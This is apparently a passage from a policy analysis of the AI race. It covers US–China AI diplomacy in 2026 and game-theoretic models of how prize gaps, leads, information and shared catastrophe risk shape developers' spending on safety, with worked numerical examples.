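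The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents entered Australian government websites by accident in 2026. If they had entered Chinese ones, China might have mistaken this for spying or covert sabotage, the first steps on the MAIM ladder. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says unauthorised access of this kind would be a likely reason to use the channel. But both governments would first have to make their companies report incidents, and then agree which ones were serious enough to pass on.

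On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the United States announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

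After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is vaguer. It quotes Xi as saying the two countries should keep AI under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

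The United States is trying to lengthen its lead by restricting China's access to chips, while using talks with China to reduce the risk of an accident or misunderstanding. China is trying to slow the restrictions by maintaining good relations with Trump and threatening to retaliate through trade. It also has leverage through minerals, since its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. Neither government has promised to slow its AI development as part of the talks.

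Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which he thought made cooperation harder. But by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, that belief also gives China less reason to use force, so chip restrictions that ended its hope of catching up could make the American lead more dangerous to hold.

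## How the winner's advantage changes spending on safety

Neither government has promised to slow down, so each has to decide how careful to be while the other may be neglecting safety. Companies face the same decision. Safety work takes researchers, chips and time that could go into getting ahead, so how much a developer does depends partly on what it would gain by winning.

### The prize gap and the incentive to hurry

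*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries trying to reach AGI. Each chooses either a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, its gain from using AGI after its rival has developed it. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one chooses the faster pace, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either chooses the faster pace, both lose *c*, the expected harm from a shared catastrophe, such as a war or an AGI that nobody can control.

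Let *A* be 100, *B* be 40 and *x* be 0.3. Two cautious countries then expect 70 each. A country that hurries alone expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40, or 82, before subtracting *c*. Hurrying therefore gains it 12, and it gains the same 12 if the rival is already hurrying, because its chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.5. In general:

- gain from hurrying = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

| What a country expects | With *c* = 8 | With *c* = 20 |
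|---|---|---|
| It hurries and its rival doesn't | 74 | 62 |
| Neither hurries | 70 | 70 |
| Both hurry | 62 | 50 |
| Its rival hurries and it doesn't | 50 | 38 |

When *c* is 8, each country does better by hurrying whatever its rival does. It expects 74 instead of 70 if the rival doesn't hurry, and 62 instead of 50 if the rival does. Both therefore hurry and expect 62, although they would each expect 70 if neither hurried. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The winner still ends up with 92, so it may well consider the race a success.

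With *c* at 20, a country no longer gains by hurrying if its rival is cautious, but it still gains if its rival hurries, so mutual caution and a race are both stable. Caution is the better choice only if a country thinks its rival is more than 12/20, or 60%, likely to be cautious too. If *c* were 100, the threshold would be 12%. A belief that haste is very dangerous therefore makes cooperation easier, even between countries that hardly trust each other, but only if both hold it.

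The gain from hurrying depends here on the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs, not on the size of the prize. If AGI were worth 1,000 to the winner and 940 to the loser, hurrying would still gain a country 12. If the winner got 100 and the loser 70, it would gain only 6, and mutual caution would be stable even with *c* at 8. So even if AGI will be worth trillions of dollars, that is a reason to hurry only if the country that comes second would miss most of the money. If Ding is right that countries gain mainly by spreading a technology through their economies, the loser's payoff, *B*, may not be far below the winner's, *A*.

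The result depends heavily on the assumption that *c* is the same whether one country hurries or both do. Under that assumption, a country whose rival is already hurrying loses nothing more by hurrying too. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption among the model's limitations. If a second hasty country added another 15 to everyone's expected losses, two hasty countries would get 47 each with *c* at 8, and a country facing a hasty rival would do better to hold back and get 50.

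A penalty of 15 that fell only on the hasty side would have a larger effect. Hurrying alone would then be worth 59 instead of 74, and hurrying against a hasty rival 47 instead of 62, so caution would be the better choice in both cases. A developer can avoid a fine or a lawsuit by being careful, but being careful doesn't protect it from a shared catastrophe if its rival is hasty.

All these numbers are invented, and Abraham and colleagues don't estimate real ones. They also assume that the two countries agree on the risks and rewards, but American and Chinese officials may disagree about them.

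### How much safety a lead allows

Developers can also choose how much safety to give up, not just whether to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a level of capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

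In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. Enmity is therefore the difference between the winner's and loser's payoffs, as a share of the winner's payoff. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Say the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability and everyone knows it. To overtake, the second team has to set its safety 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team gets about *s* − 0.2 by overtaking and (1 − *e*)*s* by letting the leader win. Overtaking pays if *es* is more than 0.2, so the leader stays ahead only if it keeps its safety at or below 0.2/*e*. For any lead:

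- winner's safety = lead ÷ prize gap, up to a maximum of 1

| Lead | Prize gap of 1 | Prize gap of 0.5 | Prize gap of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are the chance that the winner's AI works safely. With a lead of 0.25, the winner's AI is completely safe if second place is worth three quarters as much as first place, but it has a 75% chance of causing a disaster if losing is as bad as a disaster.

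### Whether it helps to know how close a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks on average when they know more about each other. The next table applies their formulas to teams with random capabilities, where capability can help a team up to twice as much as dropping all precautions would.

| Average chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
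|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, prize gap of 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, prize gap of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, prize gap of 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is just behind can be sure that a small cut in safety would change the result, while a team that knows nothing about the teams' capabilities can't tell. More information doesn't always make the race more dangerous, though. When the prize gap is small and capability matters little, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

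In this model, a team with even the smallest advantage is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the team with the lower score can still win, and varies how decisive a higher score is. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when a higher score is more decisive.

For example, suppose two evenly matched teams each have a safety of 0.5, and losing is worth nothing to them. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. In a race with a lot of luck, a team that cuts its safety to 0.4 might raise its chance of winning to 55%. Its expected value would then fall to 0.55 × 0.4, or 0.22, so the cut isn't worth making. In a more decisive race, the same cut might raise its chance to 88% and its expected value to 0.35, so the cut is worth making.

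Luck also affects whether developers are safer when they know each other's progress. Two developers that learn they are far apart can both take more care, because the follower is unlikely to catch up. If they learn they are almost level, they spend less on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck matters little, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed. In less decisive races, the first effect is often larger, and it is safer if everyone knows where they stand. However, luck also gives laggards more chance of winning, and they tend to take more risks.

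They also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If losers' AIs can cause one too, the race becomes more dangerous, because losers are often the less capable teams that cut the most corners, and because every team has less reason to be careful when its care prevents only part of the risk.

AI developers probably can't return to the ignorance in the first column of the table, because organisations such as Epoch AI publish rankings of their models. These rankings often show the leaders very close together, which is the dangerous case if the race is decisive. But keeping capabilities secret would make it harder for governments and outside researchers to check whether a model is safe. Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is, so it is hard to say whether publishing test results makes developers more or less careful.

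### Near and distant prizes

A prize that seems close is more tempting than one that is decades away. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a race that takes a fixed number of rounds. Developers earn a little in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Safe developers pay an extra cost every round. Unsafe ones work faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy others that are doing well rather than calculate their best strategy.

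The prize for winning is 10,000, and the market is worth 4 per round. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 per round, so winning is nearly all that matters. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize averages 0.01 per round, so market earnings matter far more.

In the short race, suppose unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two unsafe developers then split the prize sooner than two safe ones would, but only if they avoid a disaster. As a group, developers do better by being safe if the risk of disaster is above 33%. But an unsafe developer that competes with a safe one takes the whole prize, unless there is a disaster. Against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer wins a quarter of the prize on average, while an unsafe one that avoids a disaster wins three quarters and does so 1.5 times as fast. An individual developer therefore does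 better by being safe only if the risk is above 78%.

When the risk is between 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if they were all safe, but copying the successful ones leads them to be unsafe. In the short race, at a risk of 75%, 81% of the simulated developers were unsafe in the long run. In the million-round race with the same risk, only 13% to 20% were unsafe, depending on how likely others were to find out about unsafe work. A strategy of starting out safe and then copying the rival's last move helped a lot in the million-round race. In the short race, the rival was too far ahead by the time a developer using this strategy could respond.

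Han and colleagues warn against over-regulating when the risk is below 33%, since developers then do better by hurrying. But their calculation counts only the developers' payoffs, and the public would hardly accept a 30% chance of disaster. Han and colleagues also suggest that announcing that AGI is near could make developers less careful, a prediction of their model that they don't test on real companies.

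Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same race with a few developers competing against many others and most competing against only a few. Unsafe behaviour became less common in almost every case. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority. However, most of their simulations had about a thousand developers, while the real frontier has perhaps half a dozen.

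Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about timing with a version of their model that has many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round. Two countries agree to be cautious, and if one breaks the agreement, both hurry from then on. When *c* is 8 and interim earnings are the same whether a country hurries or is cautious, a country that breaks the agreement gains 4 if AGI arrives in that round. If it doesn't, the country loses 8, because both will be hurrying when AGI does arrive. Breaking the agreement is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above two thirds.

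A round represents the time it takes to notice that a rival is cheating and respond. Inspections make agreements more stable by shortening that time. Even a country that thinks AGI is close could keep to an agreement if it expected its rival to catch any cheating within weeks.

### Releasing too early and waiting too long

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release a product now, or test it first and release it later. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its product turns out to be safe.

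In an example that uses their formulas, each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and the two products tend to have the same faults because the firms build them in similar ways. A safe product with the market to itself earns $100 million in each of two periods. An unsafe one costs its maker $450 million in damages, after which the firm withdraws it. Testing takes one period and catches every unsafe product, so waiting is sensible. A firm that releases immediately loses $10 million on average in the first period. Its earnings in the second period depend on how much of the market it keeps when its rival arrives.

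| Expected profit of one firm, in $ million | First mover keeps 75% | First mover keeps 60% | First mover keeps 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It releases now, its rival waits | 52 | 41 | 38 |
| Both wait | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Both release now | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| It waits, its rival releases now | 26 | 37 | 40 |

At 75%, both firms release too early whatever each expects the other to do, and each makes $39 million instead of $44 million. At 55%, both wait. At 60%, each wants to do what the other does, so fear of missing out alone can start a race. Google's behaviour in 2023 resembles the 60% case. The company had mostly kept its chatbot technology from the public, then rushed to announce Bard once ChatGPT became popular.

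A first mover probably keeps a larger share of consumers, who have mostly stayed with ChatGPT, than of businesses, many of which pay several suppliers. If so, developers have more reason to rush a consumer app than a business tool, though not all of ChatGPT's share comes from being first.

Firms can also wait too long. In a modified version of the example, the products are either both safe or both unsafe, damages are $600 million, testing catches only 70% of unsafe products, and the first mover keeps 55% of the market. If both firms release now, each makes $20 million on average. But a firm that lets its rival go first learns for free from the release whether its product is safe, and makes $36 million. If both wait, each makes only $9 million, but neither wants to go first alone because that would make it just $4 million.

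This kind of waiting is bad for the firms, but it can be good for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when an unsafe product would do very great harm to society, it is usually best if neither firm releases in the first period. Firms may still prefer to release then, since they bear only part of the harm.

Choi and colleagues also work out what share of the harm it causes a firm should pay for when it has no competitors. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of its profit, the firm receives a third of the total benefit, so it should pay for a third of the harm. Its own interest then matches society's. With two firms this isn't enough, because each still wants to enter the market before the other. They suggest reducing first-mover advantages and making AI systems less alike, but recognise that governments may have few ways to do either. They therefore see a case for direct regulation,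 such as the European Union's AI Act.

Their results assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage. A developer can't do that with an open-weight model that others have already downloaded, or with an AI that has escaped its control. In those cases, trying a product out on the public is a much worse way to learn about its risks.

### Using a lead to buy time

A developer that is four months ahead can use three of them for testing and still release first. In the earlier example, where a lead earns an extra $100 million a month, the delay would cost it about $290 million. If the testing reduced the chance of a serious accident by 5 percentage points, it would be worth doing if an accident would cost the developer more than about $5.9 billion. A developer with a two-week lead couldn't test for three months without falling behind.

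The same effect appears in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the winner's safety rises with its lead. But whatever makes a lead secure can also make it more valuable. If switching costs or self-improving AI let a winner keep its position for years, it can slow down once it has won, but every developer has more reason to spend less on safety before then. Anyone who plans to race now and be careful later is relying on getting through the race safely.

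A large lead can also make the follower more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between states and finds that when rivals are very hostile, a wider gap can raise the risk of disaster, because the weaker state has little to lose by gambling on a risky technology. If the two aren't bitter rivals, or the weaker state isn't very capable, it avoids the technology until it catches up.

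The Manhattan Project gives some reason to doubt that the leader in a race will use its spare time for safety. Its scientists hurried because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany didn't have one, but the project went on at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, and hardly anyone followed him. The war with Japan was still a reason to hurry, so this isn't a clean test.

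OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when it was well ahead, and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it. In April 2025, when OpenAI's lead had shrunk to weeks, the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting only days to check new models. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient, which could explain part of the change. The two cases fit the idea that a lead gives a company more time for testing, but they come from one company, whose management and products had changed a lot in between.

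Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to the public in 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, and said it had waited until the gap between Claude and the best public models narrowed. The delay gave Anthropic time for research but probably also lost it much of the consumer market. Anthropic still overtook OpenAI among businesses later.

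### Company policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that when Anthropic rewrote this policy in February 2026, it dropped the promise for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace of development.

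OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, and to announce any such change to its requirements. Its 2018 charter makes a more generous promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A developer truly willing to help another project win would have a prize gap near zero, but OpenAI is still competing hard with Anthropic.

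Anthropic's argument fits the model by Abraham and colleagues, which assumes that a country holding back while its rival hurries gives up a good chance of winning without reducing the risk of catastrophe at all. But if each developer's AI is a separate danger, as Emery-Xu and colleagues allow, one developer's caution makes everybody somewhat safer even if its rivals keep hurrying.

If every developer would pause only with a significant lead, at most one could meet that condition, and two developers would both continue if neither had such a lead. With *c* at 20, they would get 50 each, whereas they would get 70 each if both paused. They could get the higher payoff by each promising to pause if the other did, provided they could check on each other.

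Anthropic's condition may rarely apply. A "significant lead" is a matter of judgement, but the best models have recently held first place for only weeks at a time. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused in 2026 without a comfortable lead. Their pauses were short and followed accidents that exposed the companies to lawsuits and regulation. The companies seem to have been responding more to penalties that fall only on the hasty developer than to the risk of a shared catastrophe.

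### Sharing the prize

If the prize gap makes developers hurry, each could promise in advance to share its winnings if it wins. Suppose again that the winning country gets 100, the losing country gets 40, and hurrying has a cost, *c*, of 8. If the winner gives the loser 15, they end up with 85 and 55. Hurrying then gains a country only 6, less than it costs, so mutual caution becomes stable. The total prize is unchanged, but each country can expect 70 instead of 62 because neither hurries.

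A windfall clause is a version of this for companies, in which each developer commits to donating a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The winner gives up part of its prize, and losers mind losing less because they get some satisfaction from the donations. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, so the winner can develop AI more safely.

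How well this works depends on how much the companies value the causes. The next table assumes that the leader is 0.2 ahead, the prize gap is 0.5, the prize is 100, and every company values a donated dollar at 80 cents.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance that the AI works safely | Winner expects | Loser expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| 50% | 72% | 65 | 47 |
| About 65% | 100% | 87 | 70 |

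A winner that has agreed to give away about two thirds of its prize is still more than twice as well off as it would be without the agreement, because it is now sure of having a prize. Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign such an agreement when the race is more dangerous. The benefit disappears if companies too strongly dislike the causes that receive the money, and a leader already far enough ahead to be completely safe gains nothing by signing.

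These results depend on a model in which a slightly smaller prize gap makes developers much more careful. They also require every competitor to sign the clause and believe that the others will pay. Bova and colleagues note that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal case against it. They point out that companies would often still prefer to have the clause after learning who is ahead, but this doesn't guarantee that a winner that already has the money will pay.

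OpenAI's history is the closest thing to a test of such a promise. In 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit that controlled it. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, before any investor's returns had come near the limit, and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26% instead.

A company that owns part of a rival gets a share of the prize if the rival wins, even if the rival never promised to share it. These models of AI races therefore imply that Google's stake in Anthropic should make it slightly less inclined to cut corners on safety to beat Anthropic than to beat OpenAI. But Google develops the same AI models to compete with both, so it has to move fast enough to compete with the rival it would least like to lose to.

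## Why racing can continue when winning has negative expected value

Google and its competitors could keep racing even if each of them expected to end up worse off than if nobody had built the technology. Suppose two developers are trying to build AGI. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Whoever wins, there is a 40% chance that the AGI causes a shared catastrophe, which costs each developer 200. Then:

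- the winner expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20
- the loser expects 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 200 = −80

Suppose each developer gets 0 if nobody builds AGI, minus 20 if it wins the race, and minus 80 if it loses. Winning is then worse than nobody building AGI, but 60 better than losing. A developer that is sure its rival will go ahead would therefore rather build AGI first, and the rival can reason the same way.

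### How the catastrophe cancels out

The expected harm from the catastrophe, 80, is the same for the winner and the loser, so it doesn't affect the difference between their results. If the harm were 2,000 instead of 200, the winner would expect −740 and the loser −800. The difference would still be 60, so a catastrophe ten times as bad wouldn't give either developer any more reason to let the other win. A more likely catastrophe would reduce the difference, but only because the winner would be less likely to have a safe AGI to profit from.

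The cancellation fails if waiting lowers the risk. When one developer drops out, the other may take more time to test its AGI. Write *W* for the value of a safe AGI to the winner, *D* for what the catastrophe costs each side, *q* for the chance of catastrophe if both race and *k* for the chance if one of them waits. At even odds of winning:

- gain from racing instead of waiting = ½(1 − *q*)*W* − (*q* − *k*)*D*

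With the numbers above, waiting is better if it brings the risk below 25%. If the catastrophe were a loss of 2,000, waiting would be better if it brought the risk below 38.5%. So the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal if waiting can reduce the risk even slightly, and is irrelevant only if the developer can't change the risk.

Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. That would be a mistake if holding back would have made the rival slow down too. They also think a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research that could lower the risk for both.

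### Tan's "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) builds the cancellation into a model of when to deploy AGI. Two players watch the value of AGI change over time, and each decides when to deploy. Once the value passes one threshold, deploying is better than letting the rival deploy. Deploying is better than having no AGI at all only above a second, higher threshold. Tan calls the range between the two the "suicide region" because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

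Write *V* for the value of AGI, *I* for the cost of deploying it, *s* for the chance that it is safe and *D* for the cost of a catastrophe to each player. If the follower gets no share of the prize:

- deploying beats following if *V* is above *I*/*s*
- deploying beats having no AGI if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*)/*s*

The harm from the catastrophe appears only in the second formula. The next table assumes that deploying costs 10 and that AGI is 60% likely to be safe.

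| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Deploying beats following if AGI is worth more than | Deploying beats having no AGI above | The two players gain in total above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 200 | 17 | 150 | 283 |
| 400 | 17 | 283 | 550 |

An AGI worth 100 is in the suicide region if a catastrophe causes a loss of 200. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises the value an AGI needs for deployment to make sense, but not the value at which players deploy it. The last column counts both players' losses but no one else's.

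Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the less it wants to start one. In his model of AGI, a player that holds back suffers the catastrophe anyway.

That is true only if the rival is about to deploy. Tan assumes it is, reasoning that the race is already under way. If the rival would hold back, the player loses 30 by deploying and nothing by waiting.

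The players could also do better if both waited. Tan assumes that AGI gets safer with more research time. By his formula, if a year of research makes it 60% likely to be safe, two years make it 84% likely. If both players waited for the second year, the winner would expect a gain of 42 instead of a loss of 30, and the loser would expect to lose 32 instead of 80. They deploy after one year only because each thinks the other will.

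### The critical market size

A developer with many rivals has less reason to believe that its restraint will matter. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, and existential risk rises.

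They identify a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value, while in smaller markets a firm expects to gain from achieving it. Suppose again that a safe AGI is worth 100 and a catastrophe costs 200. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% with two firms, 30% with three and 40% with four, the expected value of achieving AGI is 40, 10 and −20 respectively. The critical size then lies between three and four firms. The risks are invented, but with these payoffs any risk above one third makes the expected value negative.

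In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that firms would still race because a catastrophe would affect them even if they stayed out, and racing at least gives them a chance to win. She and her co-authors think this could be why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that giving every firm more resources brings AGI sooner in their model, but whether it makes AGI safer depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can improve safety because each firm can devote more to it, so restricting chips could make AGI less safe. They therefore consider reducing the number of competitors while giving each more support, and also creating a cautious public project to compete with private firms.

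### Racing to keep a less careful rival from winning

Many people in the industry also believe that AGI would be safer in their hands than in a rival's. Suppose each developer in the first example thinks its own AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 60% chance. It still expects −20 if it wins, but now expects −120 if it loses, so winning is better than losing by 100 rather than 60.

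Tan calls the extra 40 the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from the catastrophe multiplied by the difference in risk, so it doesn't cancel. If the loss were 2,000, the premium would be 400. The people most worried about a catastrophe therefore have the most reason to hurry, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan finds versions of this reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Each developer can sincerely believe that it is the safest, although at most one of them can be.

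Even a developer that is right about being safer can make things worse by joining the race. Suppose a rival working alone and without hurry would have a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful developer, whose own risk is 40%, enters the race, and the rival cuts corners to keep up, which raises its risk to 60%. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 50%, up from 45%. The newcomer would need a better than 75% chance of winning to bring the overall risk below 45%.

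### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the AI race, often called a prisoner's dilemma, is not one if the risk is high enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. At that level of risk, however, a developer whose rival holds back expects to lose by building AGI alone, so it would rather hold back too. The race then becomes a stag hunt, another name for the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

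The next table applies this to the first example, with even odds if both developers build.

| Risk of catastrophe | Neither builds | A developer builds alone | Both build | Its rival builds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 70 | 25 | −20 |
| 30% | 0 | 10 | −25 | −60 |
| 40% | 0 | −20 | −50 | −80 |

At 10%, both developers expect to gain from the race. At 30%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by building but both lose when both build. At 40%, neither wants to build alone, so an agreement not to build could hold without punishments if each trusted the other to keep it.

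The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the risk of catastrophe reaches *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is one third in this example. The post is partly a reply to a claim that an agreement would make sense only if the risk were well above 50%. By this formula, that claim is true only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The post notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more.

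Each developer in the 40% row should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do so. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 2,000, that threshold would fall to about 4%. A worse catastrophe also encourages restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues, because countries choose before a race begins, but not in Tan's model, because he assumes the rival will go ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, and argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. A developer that races because it expects its rival to race can therefore cause the rival to do so.

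### Whether rivals would stop in time

To end a race already under way, each developer would have to stop and know that the others had stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Advancing also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both stop, the risk ends, and they keep earning money from what they have built.

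A firm weighs the percentage by which advancing raises its profits against the risk of disaster. If another month of progress raises all its future profits by 3% and carries a 2% risk of disaster, it should continue. If the risk is 4%, it should stop, provided its rival stops too.

When the firms can see each other perfectly, they always stop by the point where the proportional gain in profit no longer exceeds the disaster rate. Each firm can stop there knowing that its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue alone, so the race ends even without a treaty.

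Competition still makes the firms stop later. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if we measure time in years, the disaster rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about 50% a year. If the two firms split the market evenly whatever they do, both stop after one year, when the disaster rate is 0.3. If a more advanced firm takes a larger share, they may continue for up to three and a half years, when the rate is 0.8.

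If each firm would take too long to learn that the other had stopped, both may keep racing until disaster strikes, which is then certain to happen eventually. The first firm to stop falls behind until its rival notices, and the rival could cause a disaster in the meantime. But in Fudenberg and Koh's main example of delayed news, the average delay would have to be more than 15 years to keep the firms racing, so slow news alone isn't much of an obstacle to stopping there.

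Distrust is a bigger problem. Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that each firm fears its rival may never stop. With an average delay of two years and a disaster rate of 1 a year, their formulas give these results.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until there is a disaster |
| 9% to 17% | They may stop at once or race until there is a disaster |
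| Above 17% | Two willing firms are less and less likely to race forever as trust grows |

These thresholds are low because the technology in the example is extremely dangerous. If the disaster rate is 0.6 a year instead of 1, the firms need to be more than 38% confident in each other to rule out an endless race. A serious but less obvious danger can therefore require more trust.

Faster news that a rival has stopped can make cooperation harder. At about 8% trust, the firms can agree to stop together if that news takes more than 2.3 years on average to arrive. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Cooperation becomes possible again below about seven months, because a firm that stops first doesn't have to wait long for its rival to follow.

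Stopping may also fail to end the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms face a risk for as long as their technology is ahead of what safety research can handle. When the firms are level with each other, both pause if their technology is only slightly past that limit, but race if it is far past it. They may race even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology can. An agreement to pause would therefore be easier to reach early.

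### How much faster a race could go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and cooperating. It models three laboratories during a "takeoff" period, which begins with AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake. A year's lead over two rivals who are tied raises a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, worth half of the industry's value, from 33% to 55%.

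| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule has no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule maximises the three laboratories' total payoff. Their AI still improves when they spend only 0.06% of their computing power on it, because in the model their computing power doubles every six months.

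Gan calculates how much a one-month delay must reduce the accumulated risk before a laboratory will accept it. If all laboratories follow a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough to offset earning the money a month later. A racing laboratory bears only a third of the losses its own speed causes, so it requires three times that reduction, or 0.75 points. The chance to take the prize from its rivals adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3.

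The share of the added risk that comes from the contest depends on whether Gan removes the prize for speed before or after making the laboratories take full account of the losses they cause. Removing the prize first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the laboratories account for their losses first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the prize then closes only 39% of the gap. The two shares average 65%. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the average is 44%.

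These inputs are assumed rather than measured. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. He cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are between 5% and 10%, though the researchers weren't asked about a full-speed takeoff. In the model, if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no contest is strong enough to make laboratories race at the assumed pace. The comparison between 18 and 69 months is therefore an illustration of how competition could speed up a takeoff, not a forecast.

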